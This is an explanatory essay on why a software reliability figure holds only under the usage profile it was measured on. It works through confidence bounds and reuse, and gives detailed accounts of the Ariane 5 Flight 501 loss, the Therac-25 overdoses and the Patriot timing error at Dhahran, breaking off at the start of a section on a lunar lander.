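# Reusing proven software under a new usage profile, from Ariane 5 to foundation models

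## What a software reliability figure describes

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failing over a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Designers of protection systems for nuclear plants or chemical works need this figure to estimate the total risk of the installation, of which the software is one part. They get it by running the program many times, on a test bench or in service, and counting the failures.

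Companies often want to apply a program's reliability figure to a new job, since reuse saves money and years of faultless service are a natural reason to prefer an old program to a new one. Whether the figure still applies depends on what it measured. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996 with navigation software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, and was lost on that flight. The same question now arises for general-purpose AI models, which one organisation (the provider) builds and tests and many others (the deployers) put to uses that the tests did not represent.

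### Fixed faults, chance inputs

A program's faults enter when someone writes or changes the code, not through wear. If the program fails on an input once, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, therefore divides all possible inputs into those for which a program always gives acceptable output and those on which it fails, which make up its *failure region*.

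All of this is deterministic, but failures are unpredictable because nobody knows exactly which inputs the program will receive next, or where the failure region lies until the program has run into it. The working assumption in *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) is that engineers must treat the inputs reaching a program from moment to moment as a random selection, in which some occur more often than others.

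"Input" has to include everything that affects the outcome, such as what earlier runs left in memory, the order and timing of signals, and the load on the computer. Strigini and Littlewood treat the readings of a control program that reads two sensors a hundred times during one manoeuvre as a single input with 200 coordinates. Under a narrower definition, the program would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the same input, and would look erratic because the definition left out something it was responding to.

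A *demand* is one occasion on which a system has to do its job, such as one flight, one alarm or one user request. The *usage profile*, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, states how often each kind of demand occurs in a given use. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated usage profile. It equals the share of the profile that falls inside the failure region, the set of demands on which the system fails.

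So a reliability figure describes a program under a particular use. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of operating systems, which customers use so differently that they experience very different reliability from identical code. They also cite a 1984 analysis by E. N. Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he studied would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Those rates depend on the pattern of use, and one of the same faults could show up in the first week of another use where the inputs that trigger it are common.

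### Adding up the demand classes

Nobody can list the probability of every single input, so engineers group similar demands into *demand classes*, which they count and test together. For a nuclear protection system, each kind of plant incident that should shut down the reactor can be a class. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of demands that belong to class $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the system fails on a demand of that class. The probability of failure on demand is then the weighted sum that Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use for such systems:

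$$Q = p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + \dots + p_m q_m$$

The $p_i$ come from the use, and they sum to one. The $q_i$ come mostly from the program.

Take an invented protection system that faces two classes of demand. It fails on 1 in 100,000 slow temperature rises and on 1 in 100 sudden losses of pressure. Two plants install identical copies. At the first plant 1% of demands are pressure losses, and at the second 11%. Over a million demands at each plant, the expected failures are:

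| Demand class | First plant: demands | First plant: failures | Second plant: demands | Second plant: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow temperature rise | 990,000 | 9.9 | 890,000 | 8.9 |
| Sudden pressure loss | 10,000 | 100 | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 109.9 | 1,000,000 | 1,108.9 |

The system fails about once in 9,100 demands at the first plant and once in 900 at the second. It has become ten times less reliable without a change to a line of code, and both $q_i$ are what they were. (Moving the system in the other direction would make it ten times more reliable.)

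Engineers can use the sum to predict reliability in a new environment without new tests. Strigini and Littlewood attach two conditions: the analyst must know the new proportions, and the reliability within each class must be the same in both environments. The second condition can fail because each $q_i$ is an average over the different demands in its class. If the pressure losses at the second plant are steeper than those at the first, more of them may fall in the failure region, which would raise $q_2$ even though the program and the class label are unchanged. Such a *within-class change* cannot be detected from the proportions.

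### What a run of clean tests supports

The true $q_i$ are unknown, and testers may never see a good system fail. Even so, a test record with no failures limits how unreliable the system can plausibly be.

Suppose the system fails on any one demand with probability $q$. It passes one test with probability $1-q$, and $N$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-q)^N$. The larger $q$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Choose a small probability $\alpha$, say 5%, below which a clean run would count as improbable luck, and find the $q$ at which the run is exactly that improbable:

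$$(1-q)^N = \alpha$$

Taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-q) = \ln \alpha$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is very nearly $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

This $q$ is the *confidence bound* at level $1-\alpha$. For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, so 3,000 failure-free tests support a claim of no more than about 1 failure in 1,000 demands. For 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6, so the same claim requires 4,600 tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the requirement for stricter targets. A claim ten times stricter requires ten times as many failure-free tests.

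The 95% figure, which is often misstated, means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a clean run of this length would occur less than one time in twenty. Ladkin and Littlewood paraphrase it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. This is looser, because the probability that a particular program meets its target also depends on what one believed about the program before the tests. The two interpretations can still require nearly the same number of tests. Strigini and Littlewood assume beforehand that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and they need 4,602 clean tests for 99% confidence that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 1,000. The formula above, solved exactly, gives 4,603. A single failure during testing raises their requirement to 6,635 tests.

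Even extensive testing supports only modest claims. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a system that has run for some period without failing has, on reasonable assumptions, only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. Aviation regulators ask for probabilities of around one in a billion for failures they class as extremely improbable, and the three billion clean trials needed to support such a figure are out of reach before a system enters service. Testing can support less extreme targets. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England must have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and Bishop and Povyakalo report that it went through 5,000 simulated demands to support that claim. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) explain in *Letter to the Editor* that the target could be this mild because the plant had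 other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system.

### The conditions on the bound

The arithmetic is easier than meeting the conditions that IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, attaches to it. The three most important are that the tests follow the same distribution as the demands in use, that the tests are independent of each other, and that the testers notice every failure.

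At the first of the two invented plants, a run of 3,000 demands would pass without a failure about seven times in ten, and the engineers could then properly claim at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 95% confidence. At the second plant, where the profile differs, the same program fails more often than that. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a corrected bound for such cases, but nothing in the plain formula shows that the profile has changed. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical. Their example is the maintenance mode in some critical software, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the program no longer performs its critical function. The supplier's operating history will usually leave that mode out. If the new use differs from the history only in that this combination sometimes occurs, the program will sometimes fail in a way that the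 record gave no sign of.

Runs of a program are not independent when one run changes the state in which the next one starts. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that succeeds 65,535 times and then always fails on the 65,536th execution because a counter overflows. They offer this as evidence that the whole statistical approach is unsound for most software. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that they never defined a trial. If engineers reset the memory before each demand, every trial starts from the same state and the counter never overflows. Nuclear protection systems normally reset after each shutdown, and real demands on them may come a year apart.

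Undetected failures weaken the bound. If testers notice only a fraction $c$ of failures, the probability that they see none in $N$ tests is $(1-cq)^N$, and the bound becomes $\ln(1/\alpha)/(cN)$. If they miss half of the failures, 3,000 tests with no observed failure support a bound of only 1 in 500. A reactor protection system is favourable here too, because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown and testers can easily see whether it did. Where the right answer is a matter of judgement, $c$ may be unknown.

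Daniels and Tudor's second example, which is harder to dismiss, is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, until 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input, and that a record gives no grounds for confidence about inputs it never contained. Littlewood and Strigini call failing to sample the relevant dates a textbook mistake. These replies are right about the mathematics, but they require somebody to have realised that the date matters, and people do miss such things. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a developer who had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that there was none. The software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

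IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence of this kind, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives no credit for predicted software failure rates. Professionals disagree about such evidence, but their views on reuse are close. Daniels and Tudor, too, hold that even a valid claim covers only the version that ran, on the same hardware and under an identical profile.

### Three kinds of reuse

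Engineers call a component *proven in use* when they claim that it is reliable enough for a new use because of its record in an earlier one. The claim can cover three different situations, and the weighted sum shows what is at stake in each:

- **The same software in a new use.** The $p_i$ change, and the $q_i$ may change as well if the demands within a class are different. Ariane 5's navigation software belongs here.
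- **Modified software in the same use.** The $p_i$ stay put and the $q_i$ are in doubt, since a repair can introduce a new fault.
- **Modified software in a new use.** Neither set of numbers carries over by itself.

Assessors in some safety-critical fields, including the nuclear industry, take the strict view that any change to software creates a new program, which must be evaluated from scratch. Strigini and Littlewood explain that nobody can put a limit on the damage a new fault might do. They add that new features change how often people use the old ones, so a modification meant to leave usage unchanged may shift the profile too. Modular design reduces the problem, because a module's long history can provide useful evidence about a new system, provided the new system uses the module in the same way as the old ones did.

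*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) describes an invented case in which a supplier of temperature sensors meets more than one of these situations. Version 1.4 of the supplier's software has run for over half a million hours in 100 installed units without a dangerous failure. In those plants extreme heat was rare, and a shutdown and restart always followed it. A new customer's process gets that hot for a few hours every day, which is still within the sensor's specification. The supplier has also had to switch to newer peripheral chips, which turn out to raise error signals more often in such conditions. Several errors now repeatedly arrive at once, with no restart in between, until a logging buffer overflows and the program stops. This happens about every two weeks, while the allowance is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. An assessor had judged the old and new uses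 "sufficiently similar", and Ladkin notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 required nothing more.

The supplier rewrites the logging code and releases version 1.5. Both the program and its use now differ from those behind the original half-million hours, so that record no longer supports a statistical claim. The supplier has to justify version 1.5 from its design documents and a formal analysis of the code, and then start collecting hours again. Another half-million failure-free hours in the hot process would support the 1-in-100,000 claim, which needs 300,000 hours at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%. That holds for customers with the same process and requirement. A customer who needs a failure rate ten times lower would have to wait for three million hours at 95% confidence.

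## How the first Ariane 5 was lost

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched the first Ariane 5 from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. It carried four Cluster satellites, which were to study interactions between the Sun and the Earth. About 40 seconds after the main engine ignited, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated that the failure would cost 288 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro.

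ESA and CNES, the French space agency that managed the programme, appointed an independent Inquiry Board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) set out the Board's findings about six weeks after the flight. Investigators had unusually good evidence: the telemetry, the program code, and both navigation units, which search parties had recovered from the swamp and savanna around the launch site. The memory of the unit that stopped last was especially useful because the rocket could transmit failure details only for the unit that stopped first.

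### Thirty seconds of flight

Steering a rocket requires knowing which way it points (its attitude) and how it is moving. On Ariane 5 this information came from an inertial reference system, a navigation unit with laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit sent its measurements to the main on-board computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles. Two units ran side by side, one active and one on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active one failed. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

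Before launch, a rocket's navigation unit has to work out which way is up and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation. This calculation, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still. After lift-off its results are meaningless, because it treats real movement as sensor error. The alignment function still kept running for about 40 seconds of flight on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5.

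One of the program's results was a number called the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. When the horizontal bias went outside this range, the conversion caused an error that the programmers had not written code to handle, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.

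ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996) gives the moment of lift-off, and the Board's findings supply the rest of the sequence:

| Seconds after main-engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The navigation units enter flight mode, and a 50-second period of continued alignment begins |
| 7.5 | The solid boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit stops |
| About 36.75 | The active unit stops for the same reason |
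| 37 to 39 | The nozzles swing to their limits |
| 39 | The rocket starts to break up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment function would have switched off |

When the active unit failed, the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The failed unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. Read that way, the data showed the rocket pointing in the wrong direction, so the computer commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and the aerodynamic load tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as intended.

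The flight had been ordinary up to that point. In *Ariane-5*, a review for ESA's bulletin, De Dalmau and Gigou report light wind and a rocket flying slightly slower than predicted, at Mach 0.53 instead of the planned 0.56. Since the number overflowed on a slightly slow flight, it would very probably have overflowed on one that went exactly to plan. The software would therefore have failed on practically every planned Ariane 5 flight, although no Ariane 4 flight had reached the conditions that made it fail.

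The Ariane 4 record could not have revealed this, and it was also too short to establish high reliability. Furniss reported in *Flight International* in 1996 that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. That count is probably too high for this version, since Ariane 4 originally used a different unit. Even 57 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate was at most about 1 in 19, at 95% confidence, and only for flights like those of Ariane 4.

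### A countdown feature from Ariane 4

The alignment function kept running after lift-off because of a requirement written more than ten years earlier for previous Ariane models. On Ariane 4, the navigation units entered flight mode 9 seconds before planned ignition, and at 5 seconds before ignition the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. Controllers wanted to be able to restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it between those two moments, but a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close before it finished. The engineers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control of the rocket. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989, on Flight 33.

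Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and could not use the feature. The project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, considers that policy well founded, because people often introduce errors when they change a program, particularly one they did not write. But she objects that running an unneeded function also carries a risk, and that the project should have weighed the two risks. She adds that even on Ariane 4 the feature was a convenience that the designers could have left out.

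The requirement may have been out of date before Ariane 5 adopted it. Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, relays an account of the feature's origin from Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board. Ariane 4's original navigation unit had mechanical gyroscopes, and its quick-alignment function was written in assembler, a low-level programming language. When engineers replaced the mechanical gyroscopes with laser ones, they rewrote the function in Ada, including the step that later overflowed. That step made little sense for laser gyroscopes, and the Board's best guess was that the mechanical ones had needed it.

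Ladkin concludes that the accident involved reusing old requirements but not software. That is right about the move from mechanical to laser gyroscopes, since none of the old code seems to have been kept. It is hard to reconcile with the next move, from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, for which the Board found the software practically unchanged. O'Halloran also partly defends the engineers. When they settled the unit's requirements, they may not have been able to foresee that Ariane 5 would not need quick alignment, because later design decisions may have made it redundant.

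### Why nobody had protected the conversion

Programmers can protect a conversion by adding code that checks whether the value fits and does something harmless if it does not. Each check takes processor time, and the project had limited the load on the navigation unit's computer to 80%. To decide where to add protection, the team analysed every operation that could raise an error. They found seven variables whose conversion might overflow and protected four of them.

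The developers left the other three variables unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed. But the source code did not mention the justification, and the project had so much documentation that an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding the assumption.

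The judgement about the horizontal bias was correct for Ariane 4 but false for Ariane 5. The Board found that the variable could not exceed the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, and that there was an adequate margin. It did not fault the reasoning about the other two variables. In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) describes the decision as correct when the engineers made it and wrong once the requirements changed. In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) also hold that the analysis was right for the Ariane 4 trajectory, and that engineers who have proved that a condition cannot occur need not check for it.

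Both descriptions are a little generous. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also found that the designers had not fully understood which values the horizontal bias could take once alignment continued into flight. Their conclusion was true for Ariane 4, but they had not done the calculation that would have established it. If they had, the file would have given a maximum horizontal velocity instead of "a large margin of safety", and an Ariane 5 engineer could have compared that maximum with the new flight path.

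### Tests that kept the unit and the trajectory apart

Ariane 5 went through extensive tests and reviews, several of which could have exposed the fault. The first opportunity was the specification of the navigation unit, but the partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it. The Board gave no reason for this, and Leveson calls it a very strange decision. The specification also declared no limits on the unit's use, although the Board thought such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

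The supplier then tested the unit against its specification, under harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5. But no test ran the unit through Ariane 5's countdown, timing and flight path, because the specification did not require it. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by mounting the unit on a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation and feeding in artificial accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the failure.

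The other main opportunity came at a simulation facility run by the firm that integrated the launcher. Engineers there simulated complete flights in a closed loop, so the computer's steering commands changed the simulated motion, which fed back into the computer. They ran the planned trajectory and versions with degraded performance, unusual atmospheric conditions and failed equipment. Much of the equipment in these tests was real, but software models replaced the two navigation units.

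The original plan had been to include the real units and supply them with simulated sensor signals. In 1992 the project dropped this for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified by the tests at equipment level.
- The facility's electronics could not produce test signals precise enough for the navigation software in the main computer.
- Engineers could simulate failures of a unit only with a model, not with real equipment.
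- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

Lions and his colleagues accepted these arguments as technically valid. But they objected that a system test also has to show that the whole system works in its particular application, and that it was risky to treat the unit as validated because it had been qualified on its own or used on Ariane 4. They thought the project should have accepted a less precise simulation that included the real unit, and demonstrated the precision of the guidance separately by analysis.

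No test therefore combined the real unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which was missing from the equipment tests, while the system simulations left out the unit. The 1992 decision relied on the equipment tests to cover what the simulations omitted, but they did not. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual flight trajectory and faithfully reproduced the chain of events, so one representative test would have been enough to find the fault.

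Reviewers could have noticed the gap. Reviews in a programme of this size catch thousands of problems, and the Board acknowledged that design errors of this type are hard to spot. It still listed the review process as a contributory factor, because the reviewers neither fully analysed the limits of the alignment software nor realised that the tests could not expose them. De Dalmau and Gigou point to an organisational reason. The project treated each piece of equipment as a single item, so it did not study the software inside in as much detail as the hardware. The software appeared only in the functional specifications that the equipment had to meet.

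### Two identical units

Duplicating a unit is a good defence against worn or defective parts. Suppose each of two units has a probability $h$ of a random hardware failure during a flight, and the failures are independent. The probability of losing both is $h^2$. If $h$ is 1 in 1,000, then $h^2$ is 1 in 1,000,000.

A design fault in shared software removes the independence. Let $d$ be the probability that a flight takes both units into the failure region of the program they share. If that alone makes both fail, the probability of losing both is

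$$d + (1-d)h^2$$

The value of $d$ was practically zero on Ariane 4, where the second unit worked as a backup, but close to one on Ariane 5. Both units ran the same code and sensed the same motion, so they computed the same oversized number within a fraction of a second of each other. A third identical unit would have changed $h^2$ to $h^3$ without changing $d$.

The shutdown rule made matters worse. The Board traced it to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Stopping a processor and switching to the standby is sensible if the processor has broken, but on this flight the rule shut down two healthy units because of a number that was not needed for the flight. The units could not restart because recalculating the rocket's attitude in flight is too difficult.

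Engineers sometimes try to restore independence by having separate teams write different programs for the same job. Leveson doubts that this helps much. She cites her experiment with John Knight as evidence that separately written versions do not fail independently, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Two teams working from a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory could both have chosen a number format that was too small, although one might well have protected the conversion or handled the error differently.

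### What the Board recommended

The engineers had assumed that software is correct until it is shown to be at fault. The Board favoured the opposite assumption, that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. Under the Board's assumption, engineers reusing the Ariane 4 code would need a reason to trust it on Ariane 5, rather than a reason to change or re-examine it. If they cited its success on Ariane 4, they would have to consider how the flights differ.

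The Board made fourteen recommendations, known as R1 to R14, and the first three bear most directly on the accident. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* gives their text:

- **R1:** switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it.
- **R2:** build a test facility with as much real equipment as is technically feasible, feed it realistic input data, and carry out complete closed-loop tests, with complete simulations before any mission.
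- **R3:** do not allow any sensor, including the navigation unit, to stop sending its best-effort data.

R1 alone would have prevented this accident, but in its narrow form it deals only with a fault that investigators had already found. R2 is meant to find other faults before flight. R3 limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. Its drawback is that a unit with a real hardware fault may keep supplying bad measurements when a healthy standby is available, so the main computer needs a way to tell good data from bad.

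ESA and CNES accepted all the recommendations. De Dalmau and Gigou report that engineers switched off alignment and every other navigation-unit function not used in flight, and changed the unit's error handling so that it would no longer shut down the processor. If the processor stopped anyway, the unit would keep sending the main computer its last valid values instead of switching to diagnostic data. Engineers also added a connection for a real navigation processor to the simulation facility.

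### Software engineering or system engineering

The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software" of the navigation unit. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, accepts the Board's chain of events but rejects this diagnosis. He argues that the programmers correctly implemented the specification they received. A programmer cannot work out from the code how fast a rocket will move sideways, because that depends on physics and mission design. The system engineers, who divide the launcher into parts and specify each part, had to supply the range of sideways speeds.

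He supports this with a thought experiment. If the designers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit result, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would presumably have called it a hardware design error. Since the failure would be the same in hardware or software, he thinks neither label identifies the cause.

In his analysis, the system engineers left three things out of the requirements for the computers. They did not list horizontal velocity, with its possible range on Ariane 5, as a quantity shared by the rocket and its computers. They also did not state that alignment should stop at lift-off, or specify how a navigation unit might fail. The design was based on the assumptions that only hardware would fail, that a failed unit would go silent, and that at most one unit would fail during a flight. On 4 June 1996 the software failed, the active unit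 sent misleading data, and both units failed.

Le Lann's later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, traces all this to a single root cause: nobody carried over the knowledge that Ariane 5 does not need alignment after lift-off. Only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known that. The rocket that flew was in effect an unintended "Ariane 4.5", with Ariane 5's trajectory and Ariane 4's alignment requirement. The next two flights, 502 and 503, had alignment switched off after lift-off, so repairing the faulty conversion could not have contributed to their success.

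The thought experiment is convincing, and Ladkin (1998), reviewing the dispute over whether explicit software contracts would have prevented the accident, also classes the accident as a requirements error. Other parts of Le Lann's case against the Board are weaker. He treats the range of the horizontal bias as an assumption that nobody had examined, but the Board found that the team had identified this variable as a risk and that partners at several levels had agreed, without the flight data, to leave it unprotected. He also describes the horizontal bias as an input to nozzle steering. In the Board's account, it was an internal check on alignment, and the nozzles moved because of the diagnostic data.

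The claim of a single root cause is also too strong. Ladkin notes that accidents usually have many necessary causes, so removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Protecting the conversion would have saved this flight, and so would keeping the unit running after the error. If the project had corrected only the requirement that Le Lann singles out, the shutdown rule would have remained, and another unexpected number could still have shut down both units.

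The Board's account better explains how one useless result could destroy a rocket, because it traces the error through the missing protection, the shutdown rule and the identical standby. Le Lann's explains why capable people did not foresee the failure. The specification contained nothing about Ariane 5 for a programmer to check the code against, so more careful programming to the same specification might not have helped. His method would require system engineers to state every such requirement and prove that the design meets it before anyone builds the parts. This would probably have forced someone to write down a range for horizontal velocity, but the proof would still depend on that range being right for the new rocket.

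ESA and CNES acted on both diagnoses. Besides correcting the software, they made the firm that integrated the launcher responsible for all the onboard software, with the new title of "software architect". De Dalmau and Gigou report that the agencies' plan also required equipment suppliers to describe how their units behave, including when they fail, and the launcher's engineers to tell suppliers how each unit would be used in flight, on normal and degraded trajectories.

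## Other systems that failed when their use changed, and how often reuse works

The decisive change on Ariane 5 was that a number grew larger than it ever had on Ariane 4. A new use can also change which safeguards surround a system, how long it runs, or what terrain it flies over. Failures of a radiation machine, an air-defence battery and a lunar lander illustrate these three changes in turn. These cases do not show how often reuse goes wrong, and studies of large projects have mostly found fewer defects in reused code.

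### A radiation machine without its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

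AECL had earlier worked with a French company, CGR, on the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were older machines with a minicomputer added for convenience. Their hardware had a history of clinical use and could work without the computer. It also kept its interlocks, which stop the beam when the machine is not set up safely. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. Its programmer reused the structure and some subroutines of the Therac-6 program. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the new program also contained Therac-20 routines.

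One of those checks concerned a turntable that moved equipment into the beam's path. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, because a cone-shaped filter in its path absorbed much of the output. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it reached the patient at full strength. The program ran several tasks at once, and they could change the same memory without proper coordination, so results could depend on the exact timing of events. Leveson and Turner conclude that these timing errors, known as race conditions, played an important part in the accidents.

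The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the deaths of Therac-25 patients in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's interlocks had prevented injuries, so nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents.

An injury-free record is weak evidence that software behind an interlock is safe. Let $s$ be the probability that the software sets up a dangerous beam during a treatment, and $b$ the probability that the interlock fails to stop it. If the two are independent, the probability of an overdose is $sb$. Suppose that a machine has given 30,000 treatments without an overdose, and that its interlock fails once in 1,000 times (both figures are invented). At 95% confidence, the record supports a claim that $sb$ is at most 1 in 10,000, so $s$ could be as high as 1 in 10. Without the interlock, $b$ is 1, and the same software could overdose one patient in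 ten. Engineers could have learned more from the older machines by counting how often the interlocks stopped the beam.

AECL's evidence was weak. The quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion, without justification. If that figure is per treatment, AECL would have needed about 750 million failure-free treatments to support it at 95% confidence.

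AECL had warnings from the first accident onwards. In June 1985 a physicist at a hospital in Marietta, Georgia, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied that it could not. On 26 July, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine repeatedly stopped and displayed "no dose", and each time the operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position and claimed that this had made the system at least 100,000 times safer.

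In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that an independent device check the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one then, and four more overdoses followed.

Leveson and Turner object to accounts that blame only a software error. They treat safety as a property of the whole system in which the software runs, and the Therac-20 supports their view, since the same error injured nobody on that machine. The lesson may be more relevant now. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

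### A hundred hours without a restart

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect Dhahran Air Base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, attributes the failure to a timing error that kept growing while the system was on.

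The Army had intended the Patriot to operate in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. It expected crews to move the system often to avoid detection, so the system would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, it stood in fixed positions and faced Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next from its speed and the time of the last detection. The radar then processes only the signals from that area, called the range gate. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the target.

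The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds, using registers of only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer had to cut it short. The errors that GAO lists match a value cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by

$$0.1 - \frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} \approx 9.54 \times 10^{-8} \text{ seconds}$$

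There are 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour. After $T$ hours, the calculated time was therefore behind by

$$36{,}000\,T \times 9.54 \times 10^{-8} \approx 0.00343\,T \text{ seconds}$$

Multiplying this by the missile's speed gives the displacement of the range gate. GAO's distances imply a speed of 2,000 metres per second, so the gate moved by nearly 7 metres for every hour of running:

| Hours of running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Displacement of range gate (metres) | Share of the gate |
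|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The 20% comes from Israeli measurements, and GAO extrapolated the 50% from them. The other percentages follow in proportion. At 50%, a target that should be in the middle of the gate is at its edge, and the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud beyond that point.

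GAO's account is imprecise on two points. It gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the displacement after 100 hours about 575 metres, still far outside the gate. It also does not explain why the whole error affected the prediction. If the computer had subtracted two times that were both slightly behind, nearly all of the error would have cancelled.

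The effects of the longer running time and the faster target multiplied. After four hours, the same error would displace the gate by about 9 metres for an aircraft at Mach 2. After 100 hours, it displaced the gate about 75 times as far for a Scud. A test against a Scud soon after start-up would have shown almost no displacement.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Project Office obtained the Israeli data, which recorded the 20% shift after eight hours. Officials considered such long runs atypical. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate how long a battery could safely run. The calculation needed only simple proportion, since a gate that moves 20% in 8 hours moves 50% in 20. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Restarting the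 system every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Army also had little data of its own from the new use. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders, which is why the warning came from them.

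### A landing site chosen after the design review

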